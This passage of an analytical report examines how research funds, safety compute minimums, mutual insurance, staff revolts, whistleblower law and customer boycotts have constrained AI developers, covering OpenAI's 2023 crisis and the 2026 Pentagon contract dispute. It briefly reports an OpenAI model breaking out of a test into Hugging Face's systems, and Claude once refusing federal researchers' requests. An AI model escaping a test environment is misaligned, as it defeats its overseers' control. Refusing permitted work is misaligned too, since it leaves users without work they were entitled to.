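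But the sums are tiny compared with what the members spend. Epoch AI, a research group, cites projections from December 2025 that Anthropic would lose $5.2 billion that year, before interest, tax and depreciation, on revenue of $4.5 billion, which implies costs of about $9.7 billion. The whole fund, which has lasted more than two years and has several other contributors, would have covered Anthropic's costs for about 11 hours. Google and Microsoft are far larger, although much of their spending is unrelated to AI. The Forum itself had revenue of $3 million in its 2025 financial year.

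The comparison is a little unfair because the members do most of their safety research in-house, but it does show that pooled research is a very small part of what they do.

### Why a shared fund does not delay a release

A shared fund can pay for research that no single company would buy. Suppose a new test for dangerous biological knowledge costs $2 million and is worth $1 million to each of four developers. None would pay for it alone, but if each contributes $500,000, each comes out $500,000 ahead.

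Some free riding remains. A fifth developer can use the test without paying if the researchers publish it. The Forum's annual report lists only the four founding companies as supporters of the fund, although Amazon and Meta are also members.

Suppose the test shows that one developer's model is dangerous, and that making it safe would take three months and cost $200 million in sales. That developer would bear the whole loss, and some of its customers would go to the other three. Its contribution to the fund is $500,000 whether or not it delays the release, so the fund gives it no reason to delay. The others could offer to compensate it, but paying a competitor to keep a product off the market would risk an antitrust case.

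Research might still help indirectly. Better tools could cut the three months to one, and in Fudenberg and Koh's model faster safety research makes it easier for firms to sustain pacing. Having much effect this way would probably cost far more than $12 million. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, wants substantial funding, mostly from industry, for an American body that would test the most powerful models before release, according to Diena.lt's *„OpenAI“, „Anthropic“ ir „Google“ nori sukurti DI standartų instituciją*.

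### A minimum share for safety

Governments or the developers themselves could require every developer to devote at least a fixed share of its computing power to safety. EconoTimes reports that Anthropic discussed two examples of what tracking computing power might involve: reserving resources for safety work and limiting the share available to AI research agents. Neither is a worked-out proposal.

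The attraction of a minimum is that it binds everyone, so no developer falls behind by spending more.

Developers would relabel their work to meet a required minimum. If the hypothetical developer with 6% had to reach 15%, it could do so by counting the work that serves both purposes, without reallocating any chips. Inspectors would need a definition of safety work that a company under commercial pressure could not stretch, and nobody has written one. A minimum share of computing power might also push developers towards experiments that use many chips when they need more researchers instead.

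A minimum safety share would also do little to slow development. If a developer raised its share from 6% to 20%, the computing power left for other work would fall from 94% to 80% of the total, a cut of about 15%. If its total computing power doubled every year, it would make up the difference in less than three months. A minimum share is therefore mainly a way to support safety research. Limiting the computing power available for capability work would slow development more directly, though developers would have more reason to evade such a limit.

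### Making developers insure each other

With insurance, developers would pay according to the danger they create rather than the effort they make. American nuclear power offers a precedent. If an accident at one large reactor costs more than that plant's own insurance covers, the operators of all the others must contribute, which gives each a financial interest in how carefully the rest run their plants.

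*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* argues for something similar in AI. Its author, Cristian Trout, works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which has an obvious interest in the subject but did not fund the research. Trout asks when insurance reduces harm compared with legal liability alone. Insurance creates moral hazard, because a firm that knows an insurer will pay has less reason to be careful. Insurers can counteract this by inspecting the firm, charging more for greater risk, making the firm bear part of the loss, or refusing to cover it unless it adopts certain safeguards. They can also pay for safety research and lobby for stricter rules. Insurance reduces harm only if these efforts outweigh the moral hazard.

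A simplified example shows how a mutual, an insurer owned by the firms it covers, might achieve this. Five developers each have $2 billion, and each could cause an accident that does $10 billion of damage. At one of them, Firm A, a safeguard costing $30 million a year would reduce the yearly chance of an accident by one percentage point, preventing $100 million of expected damage a year.

Without insurance, A can lose no more than its $2 billion, so the safeguard saves A only $20 million a year and A does not buy it. In a mutual where the five firms share every loss equally, A would still pay $2 billion after an accident and the safeguard would still save it $20 million, so A would have no more reason to be careful. But the safeguard would now also save the other four firms $80 million between them, so they would have good reason to require it for A's cover. Victims would also receive the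 full $10 billion instead of $2 billion.

Trout expects insurance to do the most good for catastrophes that hurt people other than the insured firm's customers, because markets do little to prevent these and people are worst at judging them. It would add much less for small risks and faulty products, where customers and courts already press firms. On this view, insurance looks promising for the AI industry. Developers are racing for market share, their safety research benefits rivals who did not pay for it, and many are young companies with overconfident founders. An AI accident equivalent to Three Mile Island would also damage every developer's reputation.

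But insurance has often failed to make firms safer. Critics whom Trout cites describe insurers that did not control moral hazard, did not coordinate with each other, or underpriced risk to win customers. Some encouraged firms to avoid liability by ticking boxes or hiding information. How well insurers do depends on the type of firm, risk and insurer, and on the structure of the insurance market.

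Trout therefore recommends a single specialised insurer, ideally a mutual, to cover a few major developers for the catastrophic risks that ordinary policies usually exclude. A lone insurer would have no competitor to undercut. Trout does not expect one to emerge without government intervention, and proposes a narrow but demanding legal duty to insure. A developer could not meet this duty through an insurer it alone owns, because no other firm would then have a reason to watch it. The scheme would work best if developers were liable even without proof of fault, or if the law placed all liability on them.

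Unlike a research fund, a mutual insurer could make a release more expensive or stop it. If the law required insurance and the mutual refused to cover a model until its developer had tested it further, the developer would have to wait. But the members compete with each other, so they might use this power to hold up a rival's product. A developer would also be reluctant to show its unreleased models to inspectors who answer to its competitors. Independent inspectors bound to secrecy would reduce both problems.

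The mutual would also have to price disasters that have never happened, for technology that changes within months. Its members can pay only what they have between them, which is $10 billion in the example, so they would have no financial reason to distinguish an accident that does $10 billion of damage from one that does $1 trillion.

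## OpenAI's staff in 2023 and 2024

A developer cannot train new models without its staff, which should give them more power over it than a research fund or a published policy has. OpenAI's employees tested that power twice in seven months. In November 2023 nearly all of them demanded the return of a dismissed chief executive, and he was back within two days. In the spring of 2024 a small group of safety researchers resigned or protested, and won little beyond the right to criticise the company after leaving.

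### Four days in November 2023

In November 2023, OpenAI was controlled by a nonprofit board whose duty was to the mission of making AI benefit humanity, not to investors. On 17 November the board dismissed Sam Altman, saying it could no longer trust him (Metz, Mickle and Isaac, 2023, *OpenAI Staff Threatens Exodus, Jeopardizing Company's Future*). The board did not give a dispute over safety as its reason.

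On the Monday, employees sent the board a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft unless every director resigned, the board appointed two new independent directors, and Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, returned. An early FOX Business report, *OpenAI's employees revolt, threaten to quit unless board reinstates Altman and resigns*, counted more than 500 signatures. By the end of the day, 747 of 770 employees (97%) had signed, according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt* (2023). They included Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist and a director, who had voted to remove Altman. The other three directors resisted until late on Tuesday night, when Altman got his job back.

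Neowin's *Over half of OpenAI's employees may quit unless the board leaves* reproduces part of the letter, in which the staff accuse the board of having told managers that letting the company be destroyed "would be consistent with the mission". A nonprofit that thought its company was making the world less safe should be willing to close it, so the board's position could be right in principle. But the staff would have carried on at Microsoft, where the board had no say, so letting OpenAI collapse would have done little to slow AI development and might have left it with less oversight.

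### Why the board had to take the threat seriously

A threat to resign is usually weak because people who resign lose their salary and may not find as good a job. Microsoft removed most of that risk. It had announced a new subsidiary under Altman and Brockman and, according to the letter, had assured OpenAI's employees that it had jobs there for all of them. The signatories wrote that they "may choose to resign", and then that they would do so "imminently" unless the board met their demands. The board could still doubt that all of them would leave, but if only a third had, OpenAI would have lost about 250 people at once.

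The staff also had money at stake. Investors led by Thrive Capital were about to buy employees' shares at a price that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion. Clark, Holmes and Victor reported in *OpenAI's $86 Billion Share Sale in Jeopardy Following Altman Firing* that the dismissal had put the deal in doubt. After Altman returned, the sale was set to proceed. Heeter and Clark reported in *Thrive-Led OpenAI Tender to Continue After Altman Returns* that the investors planned to buy up to $1 billion of stock, and possibly more, from employees and other shareholders. If the staff had sold all $1 billion in equal amounts, each would have received about $1.3 million.

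The sale also made each employee's choice depend on everyone else's. Someone who stayed loyal to the board while all the others left would have owned shares in a company with no other staff, so each signature gave the rest more reason to sign. The jump from 500 to 747 signatures within a day looks like one of Granovetter's chains, in which each person who joins prompts the next to join. It could equally be like Weber's example of people opening umbrellas when it rains, because most of the staff probably had the same reasons to sign from the start.

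Investors also pressed the board. The South China Morning Post's *Nearly all OpenAI staff threaten to go to Microsoft unless board quits* reports that they were trying to bring Altman back, and that Microsoft, the largest of them, had signalled it would not object. Because investors could not dismiss a nonprofit's directors, the staff's threat to leave probably decided the matter, though that threat depended on Microsoft's job offer.

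### The same threat against a cautious board

Staff can use this kind of leverage against safety as well as for it. Suppose a board delays a model by six months for extra testing, and the delay cuts the company's value by 10%. An employee with $2 million in shares loses $200,000 on paper. If a faster rival then offers to hire all the staff, they could use the same kind of letter to force the board to release the model.

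OpenAI's staff could also threaten to leave unless management *agreed* to a delay. But each would then be giving up $200,000 for a benefit that went mostly to other people, and they would need a more careful employer that could hire them all. In November 2023 the staff's loyalty to Altman, their anger at the board and their financial interest all favored his return. The episode is therefore very weak evidence of how many would have acted against their financial interest.

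### Agreements that bought silence

In May 2024 several safety researchers left OpenAI, including Sutskever and Jan Leike, who had led the team that the company had promised a fifth of its computing power. On 17 May the Vox journalist Kelsey Piper explained why people who left tended to say so little. In a passage quoted by Willison (2024), she wrote that OpenAI gave departing staff an agreement that forbade them to criticise the company for the rest of their lives, or even to admit that the agreement existed. Anyone who refused to sign it, or later broke it, could lose all their vested equity.

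Vested equity means shares an employee has already earned. People at start-ups often accept lower salaries in return for equity, so OpenAI was threatening to take back pay for work its staff had already done. An employment lawyer quoted by Business Insider called this "egregious and unusual".

In Hirschman's terms, the agreement allowed exit without voice, so when a safety researcher left, neither recruits nor regulators could learn why. Speaking out also posed a public good problem, since everyone might benefit from a warning but the person who gave it would bear the loss. Daniel Kokotajlo, an OpenAI researcher who refused to sign, risked losing nearly $2 million, according to *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026).

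Altman apologised the day after Piper's story. In a post that Pixel Envy's *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees* reproduces, he wrote that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity, that the provision allowing it should never have existed, and that he had not known about it. The following Wednesday Vox published company documents, including April 2023 papers that Altman had signed for the holding company that handled staff equity. Gizmodo's *How OpenAI Used Equity to Silence Dissent* takes his signature as a sign that he did know. He may have signed without reading the terms, but he was still responsible for them.

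OpenAI gave way within about a week of the first story. In a memo seen by CNBC, it told former employees that it had not cancelled any vested equity and never would, and that it would not enforce the ban on criticism. It also removed the ban from its standard exit agreement and released former staff from it, except where the company had also agreed not to criticise them.

Publicity very probably caused the change, because the equity terms were at least a year old and OpenAI withdrew them only days after they became public. The reading list *Articles about recent OpenAI departures* records Altman's statement that the company was already fixing its paperwork. That might explain new forms for future leavers, but it doesn't explain well why OpenAI suddenly released people who had already signed.

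### Thirteen signatures

On 4 June 2024 thirteen people published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Eleven were current or former OpenAI staff, one worked at Google DeepMind and one used to work there, according to VentureBeat's *More OpenAI researchers slam company on safety*. Three prominent AI researchers, Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, endorsed the letter. The signatories who still worked at OpenAI withheld their names, although nearly all of the company's staff had been willing to put their names to a letter in November 2023.

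The group complained that whistleblower laws mostly protect people who report crimes, while many of the dangers they feared involved nothing illegal. Their letter asked AI companies for four commitments. William Saunders, a former OpenAI researcher, explains these requests in *My Perspective On "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence"*. He wanted concerns to reach people who could act on them, so that no one had to rely on the company alone to deal with them. He also distinguishes trade secrets, which a rival could use to copy a system, from other confidential information, such as internal discussions.

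| Request | Outcome at OpenAI |
|---|---|
| No agreements that forbid criticism about risks, and no loss of equity for it | Mostly granted in May, before the letter appeared |
| An anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and an independent expert body | Partly met: California now requires an anonymous channel inside the company, but not one to an independent body |
| A culture in which staff may raise concerns with the public, regulators and outside experts, if they protect trade secrets | Partly met: former staff can criticise the company, and California protects some reports to the authorities |
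| No retaliation against staff who publish confidential information about risks after other channels have failed | Apparently not met, and California's law does not require it |

Staff still appear to take a risk when they talk to outside experts. In 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers whom it accused of giving confidential information to a safety organisation, as reported in Common Dreams' *'Looks Like They're Firing Whistleblowers'*.

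### Why staff won some demands and not others

OpenAI could keep selling ChatGPT without its safety researchers, but not without 97% of its employees. When the safety researchers left, the company disbanded their team instead of giving it more computing power. Their departure may even have helped management by removing the people most likely to object to its next decision.

OpenAI gave in over the silence agreements even though the critics were few. Almost everyone at the company owned equity, including people with no interest in AI safety, and any of them might leave one day. Recruits would also have wondered whether their shares were really theirs. Most of the staff could therefore share the complaint once Piper's story had broken the secrecy that kept former employees from comparing their experiences.

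OpenAI also lost little by granting the demand. If it had never cancelled anyone's equity, as Altman said, it gave up only the ability to threaten to do so. Letting staff publish confidential information would have been a much bigger concession, because management could not know in advance what staff would reveal. Similarly, when Altman returned in 2023, the directors lost their authority, while the company recovered its chief executive, its staff and its share sale.

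The staff did not win anything in either episode that would have put OpenAI behind its rivals. The closest test was the dispute over computing power, which the safety researchers lost. The two episodes differ in too many ways to tell which difference mattered most, but how far a demand would have set OpenAI back seems at least as important as how many people made it.

### What the law protects now

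California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 29 September 2025, was a response to some of these complaints. It forbids AI developers to retaliate against any employee who reports a violation of SB 53. Employees who report dangers that don't involve breaking any law are protected only if they are "covered employees", meaning those whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents, as LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* explains. An engineer who trains models and notices such a danger may not qualify.

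California's law protects covered employees who report concerns to a manager, the state's attorney general or a federal authority, but not those who go to a newspaper. Large developers must also let covered employees report concerns anonymously inside the company. According to Greenberg Traurig's *California Expands Whistleblower Retaliation Protections for Employees in the AI Sector* (2025), the employer has to update the employee on its investigation every month and send summaries to its officers and directors every quarter. The summaries give directors information that managers might otherwise keep from them, but the law doesn't require directors to act on it.

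To be covered by SB 53, legal but dangerous conduct must also be capable of killing or injuring more than 50 people or doing more than $1 billion of damage. Sayidali and colleagues give the example of an employee who foresaw that an OpenAI model might break out of a test and into Hugging Face's systems, as one did in 2026. SB 53's protection for catastrophic risks would not apply unless the employee expected harm above those thresholds.

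Retaliation is hard to prove even where the law forbids it, because the employer can nearly always offer another reason for a dismissal. A lawsuit against Elon Musk's company xAI may show how courts treat such disputes. Devin Kim, a former xAI engineer, sued in June 2026, claiming that a superior fired him just before he was due to present to company leaders on safety. He is suing under California law, according to The Spokesman-Review's *Musk's xAI accused of illegally firing engineer who raised safety concerns*.

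No federal law yet protects AI employees specifically. In May 2025 Senator Chuck Grassley, a Republican, introduced the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* in the US Senate with support from both parties. It would protect people who report a "substantial and specific" danger to public safety, public health or national security, even if nobody has broken a law and the danger falls well short of a catastrophe. In June 2026 Grassley and the Democrat Chris Coons proposed nearly the same text as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. But the Senate had not begun to debate the defence bill by early November, according to MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension*. In late September Grassley also tried to pass the 2025 bill by unanimous consent, which a single senator can block. It was still pending in November, according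 to The Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026).

Federal action could also weaken California's safety laws. In June 2026, House members Lori Trahan and Jay Obernolte released a draft bill that combined whistleblower protections with a three-year block on state laws about how developers build models. They later split it into separate bills. The one on frontier models, the FRONTIER Act, would replace state safety laws like California's with federal rules, according to Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*. Trahan has since been rewriting it to override only state laws that are less strict, and may go ahead without Obernolte, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*.

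## Customers leaving ChatGPT over the Pentagon contract

A customer can leave an AI developer more easily than an employee can, because switching chatbots takes a few minutes and puts no shares at risk. In late February 2026, many people deleted ChatGPT because OpenAI had agreed to supply the American military hours after Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms. OpenAI announced changes to its contract within three days. The Pentagon, itself a large customer, punished Anthropic for refusing.

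### The two uses Anthropic refused

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's model, Claude, since 2024. In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms for military users ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons kill without human oversight. Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing these terms and could not see what the military asked Claude to do, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

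In autumn 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept the two on surveillance and autonomous killing. Amodei argued that lawmakers had not anticipated the surveillance AI makes possible, and that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous killing. On 24 February Pete Hegseth, the defense secretary, gave Anthropic three days to agree. Otherwise he would designate it a supply chain risk, a label meant for suppliers that might sabotage military systems, or use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions. The court later noted that Hegseth was threatening to treat Anthropic both as a danger to national security and as essential to it.

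Hegseth also told Anthropic that the Pentagon had many other suppliers, none of which had raised such concerns. A buyer can replace any supplier that insists on a safeguard if another will do without it. Staff at Google and OpenAI tried to prevent this with an open letter called "We Will Not Be Divided", which asked both companies to "stand together" and refuse the same two uses, according to Engadget's *Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter in 'solidarity' with Anthropic*. Axios' *Google, OpenAI workers push for military AI limits* (2026) reports that more than 200 people had signed by 27 February.

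Amodei publicly refused Hegseth's terms on 26 February. The next afternoon President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth announced the designation about an hour later. OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours.

### What OpenAI signed, and what it changed

Altman had said the same day that OpenAI shared Anthropic's red lines, according to Axios' *Sam Altman says OpenAI shares Anthropic's red lines in Pentagon fight* (2026). But the Pentagon contract wording in OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) allows "all lawful purposes". OpenAI relied more on practical controls: its models would run only on cloud servers and not on weapons themselves, it would operate its own filters, and its staff with security clearances would stay involved. This gave OpenAI some basis for claiming better protection than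 Anthropic, whose terms depended on the military keeping its word.

The original wording on surveillance covered only "private information". As Axios' *Scoop* (2026) explains, this left out location records, web browsing data and financial details that the government could buy from data brokers. OpenAI published additional terms on Monday 2 March.

| | Original contract | After the changes of 2 March |
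|---|---|---|
| Surveillance of Americans | No "unconstrained monitoring" of private information | No intentional domestic surveillance |
| Data bought from brokers | Not mentioned | No deliberate tracking of Americans with such data |
| Military intelligence agencies, such as the NSA | Not excluded | Excluded unless they make a new agreement, according to OpenAI |
| Autonomous weapons | OpenAI's models may not direct them where law or Pentagon policy requires human control | No change |

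The ban on using purchased data closed a real gap, but the words "intentional" and "deliberate" might let an agency that collected Americans' data while watching foreigners claim that it had not meant to. The Intercept (2026) reported that OpenAI's muddled messages that week had raised further questions about how far it would go along with the government. Noam Brown, an OpenAI researcher, said the new wording addressed legitimate questions about legal forms of surveillance, but that people should not have to trust AI labs or intelligence agencies for their safety. Sarah Shoker, who used to lead OpenAI's geopolitics team, told TechRadar that secrecy would make it very hard to learn how military AI affects civilians.

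The new terms changed nothing on weapons, which were half of the dispute. The two sides had not yet formally signed them when Axios reported on the deal.

### How many people left

A campaign called QuitGPT urged people to leave ChatGPT. *ChatGPT Uninstalls Surge Amidst Deal With US Department of War* (Lee, 2026) reports the most dramatic figures, which come from Sensor Tower, a company that tracks app use. The table shows changes relative to the previous day, except where it gives another comparison.

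| Measure in the United States | ChatGPT | Claude |
|---|---|---|
| Uninstalls, 28 February | Up 295% | Not given |
| Downloads, 28 February | Down 13% | Up 51% |
| Rank in Apple's App Store, 28 February | 2nd | 1st |
| Daily users, 28 February | Down 13% | Up 5% |
| Daily users compared with the previous week | Down 2% | Not given |

The boycott looks much larger by some of these measures than by others. Uninstalls nearly quadrupled in a day, but Lee does not say how many there were, and someone who deletes the app can still use the website or forget to cancel a subscription. Claude passed ChatGPT in daily American downloads for the first time on 2 March. Downloads mostly count new users, so Claude could lead even though ChatGPT's mobile audience was 60 times as large. Daily use is probably the best measure, and by that measure ChatGPT had lost very little.

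Claude was already rising in the app rankings before the dispute. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Anthropic's Claude overtakes ChatGPT in App Store as users boycott*, reports that it ranked 42nd in Apple's store until Anthropic ran advertisements during the Super Bowl in February, and that it stayed in the top ten from then on. By Lee's figures, it was more than 20 places below first on 22 February, so the two accounts disagree about how far it had climbed before the dispute. On Google's app store, ChatGPT was still ahead on 2 March, ranking second while Claude ranked fifth.

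QuitGPT's own totals are harder to interpret because they combine people who cancelled a subscription, people who promised to stop using ChatGPT and people who shared the campaign online. The campaign first claimed that more than 1.5 million people had acted, according to Farrant's *'Cancel ChatGPT'*, and then more than 2.5 million, according to Fox 13 News' *Boycott movement against ChatGPT grows amid OpenAI's Pentagon deal* (2026). Even if all 2.5 million had left, they would have made up less than 0.3% of ChatGPT's 900 million weekly users.

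A small share of users could still matter if they were paying subscribers. If all 2.5 million people in QuitGPT's total had cancelled $20-a-month subscriptions, OpenAI would have lost $600 million a year. The Pentagon contract was worth up to $200 million, and losing about 830,000 subscribers for a year, a third of QuitGPT's total, would have cost OpenAI that much. The number of actual cancellations is unknown, but it was probably well below QuitGPT's total, since sharing a post is much easier than giving up a tool one uses every day.

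### Whether the switchers stayed

Sensor Tower's figures end on 3 March, too early to show whether people went back to ChatGPT. Better data exist for businesses. Ramp, a corporate card provider, tracks which AI products its American business customers pay for. Its data cover more than 50,000 businesses, according to VentureBeat (2026).

Ramp's *Anthropic's breakout month* (2026) reports that 19.5% of businesses in its data paid for Anthropic and 35.9% paid for OpenAI in January, the month before Hegseth's ultimatum. Ramp's *Anthropic beats OpenAI on business adoption* reports that Anthropic overtook OpenAI for the first time in April, by 34.4% to 32.3%. Anthropic's share rose by 2.8 percentage points in January and by an average of five points a month over the next three months.

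Anthropic's growth sped up around the time of the dispute, and its refusal may have helped. But its share of these businesses had already risen from one in 25 to one in five in the year to January, and its new products for business offer a simpler explanation. Most of the new customers do not seem to have left OpenAI. Businesses can pay for both, and between January and April Anthropic gained 14.9 percentage points while OpenAI lost 3.6. Ramp's economist, Ara Kharazian, doubted that Anthropic would keep its lead, according to Axios' *Anthropic overtakes OpenAI in workplace AI adoption* (2026).

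### Whether the boycott changed the contract

Public anger almost certainly led to the amendment. On Saturday OpenAI defended its contract as having more guardrails than any earlier agreement for classified work. By Monday Altman had gone back to Emil Michael, the Pentagon official who handled the talks, to rework it. In a message to staff that he later made public, he wrote that OpenAI should not have rushed the announcement and that it "looked opportunistic and sloppy". The Pentagon had reason to agree to changes, because it had just lost one supplier and was trying to persuade the public that it did not want to spy on Americans.

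It is much less clear that the departing customers made the difference, because OpenAI's staff were pressing the company at the same time. The Decoder counted nearly 50 of them among the open letter's early signatories, and Hvylya, citing The Atlantic, reported nearly 100 soon after the deal. The protest was much smaller than the 2023 revolt. A hundred signatures would have been only 13% of OpenAI's staff even then, and the letter did not threaten a mass resignation. But some employees questioned the contract in public, and Altman addressed his explanation to staff first. Another article in The Decoder credits both the employees and the cancellations.

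The changes also suggest that OpenAI was responding to critics who had read the contract closely. They dealt with purchased data and intelligence agencies, and Brown explained them in those terms, whereas QuitGPT was urging people to leave ChatGPT altogether. OpenAI published the new terms on 2 March. The next day, uninstalls rose by another 8% and QuitGPT still held a protest outside OpenAI's headquarters.

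Other support for Anthropic came too late to explain the amendment. The open letter eventually had nearly 900 signatures. Employees of OpenAI and Google, acting in a personal capacity, filed court briefs supporting Anthropic after it sued on 9 March. Fortune (2026) reported on 10 March that Caitlin Kalinowski, who had led OpenAI's hardware and robotics work, had resigned over the contract.

Research on earlier boycotts suggests how a small loss of customers could still have mattered. Brayden King, a management professor (not the King of the chemical industry study), examined 133 American boycotts of 177 companies between 1990 and 2005. About 25% led to a concession, according to Kellogg School of Management's *Boycotts and the bottom line* (2011). Sources disagree on whether his earlier study found a higher rate. NewsOne's *Some Boycotts Are Effective But Not For the Reason You Think* reports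 that 53 of 144 firms (37%) gave in, but the Scholars Strategy Network gives 25% for that study too. National newspapers had covered all the boycotts in both studies, so the success rate for boycotts in general is probably lower.

Media coverage best predicted whether these boycotts succeeded, ahead of the number of people who signed a petition or stopped buying, according to *Do Boycotts Work?* from Northwestern's Institute for Policy Research. Most of the boycotts did not work by reducing sales. Kellogg Insight's *In an Era of Easy Outrage, When Should Brands Take a Stand?* reports that when King and his colleagues checked purchase records, people who believed they had joined a boycott had bought as much as people who had not. A target's share price fell by an average of half a percent when a boycott began, and by 0.7% for each day of national coverage. *The Tactical Disruptiveness of Social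 Movements* (King, 2011) also found that public demonstrations and celebrity support brought more coverage but did not affect the initial fall in share price.

OpenAI had no publicly traded shares in March 2026, so losing customers could not hurt it directly through the stock market. But the rest of King's account fits well. Claude's rise to first place gave journalists a simple story with a winner and a loser, and kept attention on a contract that few users would have read. If his account is right, the people who left helped change the contract mainly by making news, even though most of ChatGPT's users stayed.

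The concession was also limited. OpenAI kept the contract, and the Pentagon gave up uses it said it had never wanted. As with the agreements that had silenced former staff, OpenAI could grant the demand without falling behind its rivals. McDonnell and King describe how boycotted companies sometimes defend their image with claims about their good works without conceding anything. OpenAI conceded something and also defended its image, by presenting the new terms as making its existing principles clearer.

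### The Pentagon punishes caution

A government that dislikes a supplier's terms can buy from someone else, and Amodei had repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon switch. Hegseth went much further by forbidding any company that did business with the military to do business with Anthropic, even on work unrelated to defence. The court in California called this a secondary boycott.

More than 100 business customers contacted Anthropic with fears or doubts about doing business with it. One partner replaced Claude with a competitor's model for work it was doing for the Food and Drug Administration. Anthropic told the court that the full measures could cost it "multiple billions of dollars" of revenue in 2026. Anthropic was suing over its losses, so it had reason to estimate them high, but even $2 billion would be more than three times what OpenAI would have lost if everyone in QuitGPT's total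 had cancelled a $20 subscription.

The Pentagon designated Anthropic under two laws, so Anthropic had to bring two cases. It won one and has so far lost the other.

| | District court, California | Appeals court, Washington, D.C. |
|---|---|---|
| Law behind the designation | A defence procurement statute, 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Emergency request | Granted on 26 March | Refused on 8 April |
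| Main ruling | For Anthropic, 27 August | Against Anthropic, 25 September, by two votes to one |
| Must the supplier pose a risk of malicious action? | Yes | No |
| Did the government punish Anthropic for speaking out? | Yes | No, it was responding to the failed negotiations |

The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found it hard to believe that the government feared sabotage. Anthropic could not access a model once the military had installed it, and the government no longer disputed this. On 4 March, a day after the formal designation, Michael emailed Amodei a draft contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here". Officials later discussed using Mythos, a new Anthropic model, for sensitive cybersecurity work.

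The appeals court deferred far more to the government. According to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), the court accepted that a model might refuse to cooperate during a military operation, partly because Claude had once declined to answer researchers at a federal agency. The agency had been using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, and Anthropic had since fixed the problem. The dissenting judge thought the 2018 act did require malicious intent.

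On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, 2026). Courts rarely grant such requests, but the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer thinks this one has a better chance than most because of the dissent and the conflicting ruling in California (*Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld*, 2026). For now the designation stands, and some contractors may have to find out where they use Claude in government work, report it, and stop if the Pentagon tells them to.

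The ruling may also affect other developers. Seventeen former national security officials told the court in October that no company could keep a promise to develop AI safely if any safeguard the Pentagon disliked could lead to a designation, according to MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*.

The two-firm stag hunt gives a rough idea of the effect. In this game, a firm is careful only if it thinks its rival is more than two-thirds likely to be careful too. Suppose a powerful customer punishes any firm that is careful alone, cutting its payoff from 1 to 0. If *p* is the chance that the rival is careful, being careful is then worth 3*p* and being fast is still worth 2 + 0.5*p*, so the firm needs to be more than 80% sure. OpenAI seems to have understood that the precedent was bad for it too. It told the government not to designate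 Anthropic, and asked it to offer every developer the terms that OpenAI had accepted. But by signing within hours of Anthropic's refusal, OpenAI also showed the Pentagon how quickly it could find another supplier.

### Whether buyers reward safety research

Anthropic refused partly on safety grounds, because it thought Claude was too unreliable to control weapons. The QuitGPT campaign raised other concerns as well, accusing OpenAI of enabling mass surveillance and "killer robots" for profit. Some users also objected to a $25 million donation by Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, to a group supporting Trump, according to Axios' *Claude dethrones ChatGPT as top U.S. app after Pentagon saga*. OpenAI's spending on model safety was not a prominent complaint.

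The campaign recommended Claude and Google's Gemini. It also suggested several smaller chatbots because they offered more privacy or were open-source. Although Google had taken no part in the dispute, Gemini's American downloads grew by 9% a day over the two days when the dispute peaked, compared with a recent average of 2%.

Anthropic had also just weakened its main safety commitment. On 24 February, the day of Hegseth's ultimatum, it withdrew its promise to pause dangerous development. Claude reached the top of Apple's App Store four days later, and Anthropic still gained a reputation for principle that week. New users may not have heard about the change, or may have cared more about surveillance and weapons.

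Ramp's data show what businesses buy but not why. A business might choose Claude because it writes better code, makes fewer costly mistakes, or comes from a developer that seems trustworthy. Only a buyer with the last reason would be rewarding the developer for research on catastrophic risks, and even that buyer would be relying on an impression. Nobody has yet shown that customers move to a developer because it spends more on such research. Customers who wanted to do so would struggle to compare developers, which have no common way of measuring that spending. They would also find a 6% share of research computing much harder to understand than a refusal to let the Pentagon use a chatbot for surveillance.

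## The 2026 staff letter on pacing, and the resignation and firings that followed

If employees persuade only their own company to be more careful, that company may fall behind its rivals. In July 2026 more than a thousand people from competing AI companies avoided this problem by signing a joint letter to the US government. In September one of them, Jacob Coxon, resigned from Anthropic with a warning that reached millions of people, and within days the heads of rival developers said they wanted to slow down. In October OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers who had worked closely with outside groups.

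### A request for tools, not a slowdown

On 28 July *Pacing the Frontier* asked the US government to support international work on "technical and governance tools" for controlling the speed of automated AI research. Its signatories reasoned that AI companies might soon automate their own research, and that progress could then become too fast for anyone to understand or control the results. Society might need more time, but no company or country wants to slow down alone, and there is not yet a way to slow them all down at once.

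The letter's signers did not ask anyone to slow down yet, which some of the coverage missed. Gold reported for CNN, in *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown*, that they had urged the government to slow AI development so that safety measures could catch up.

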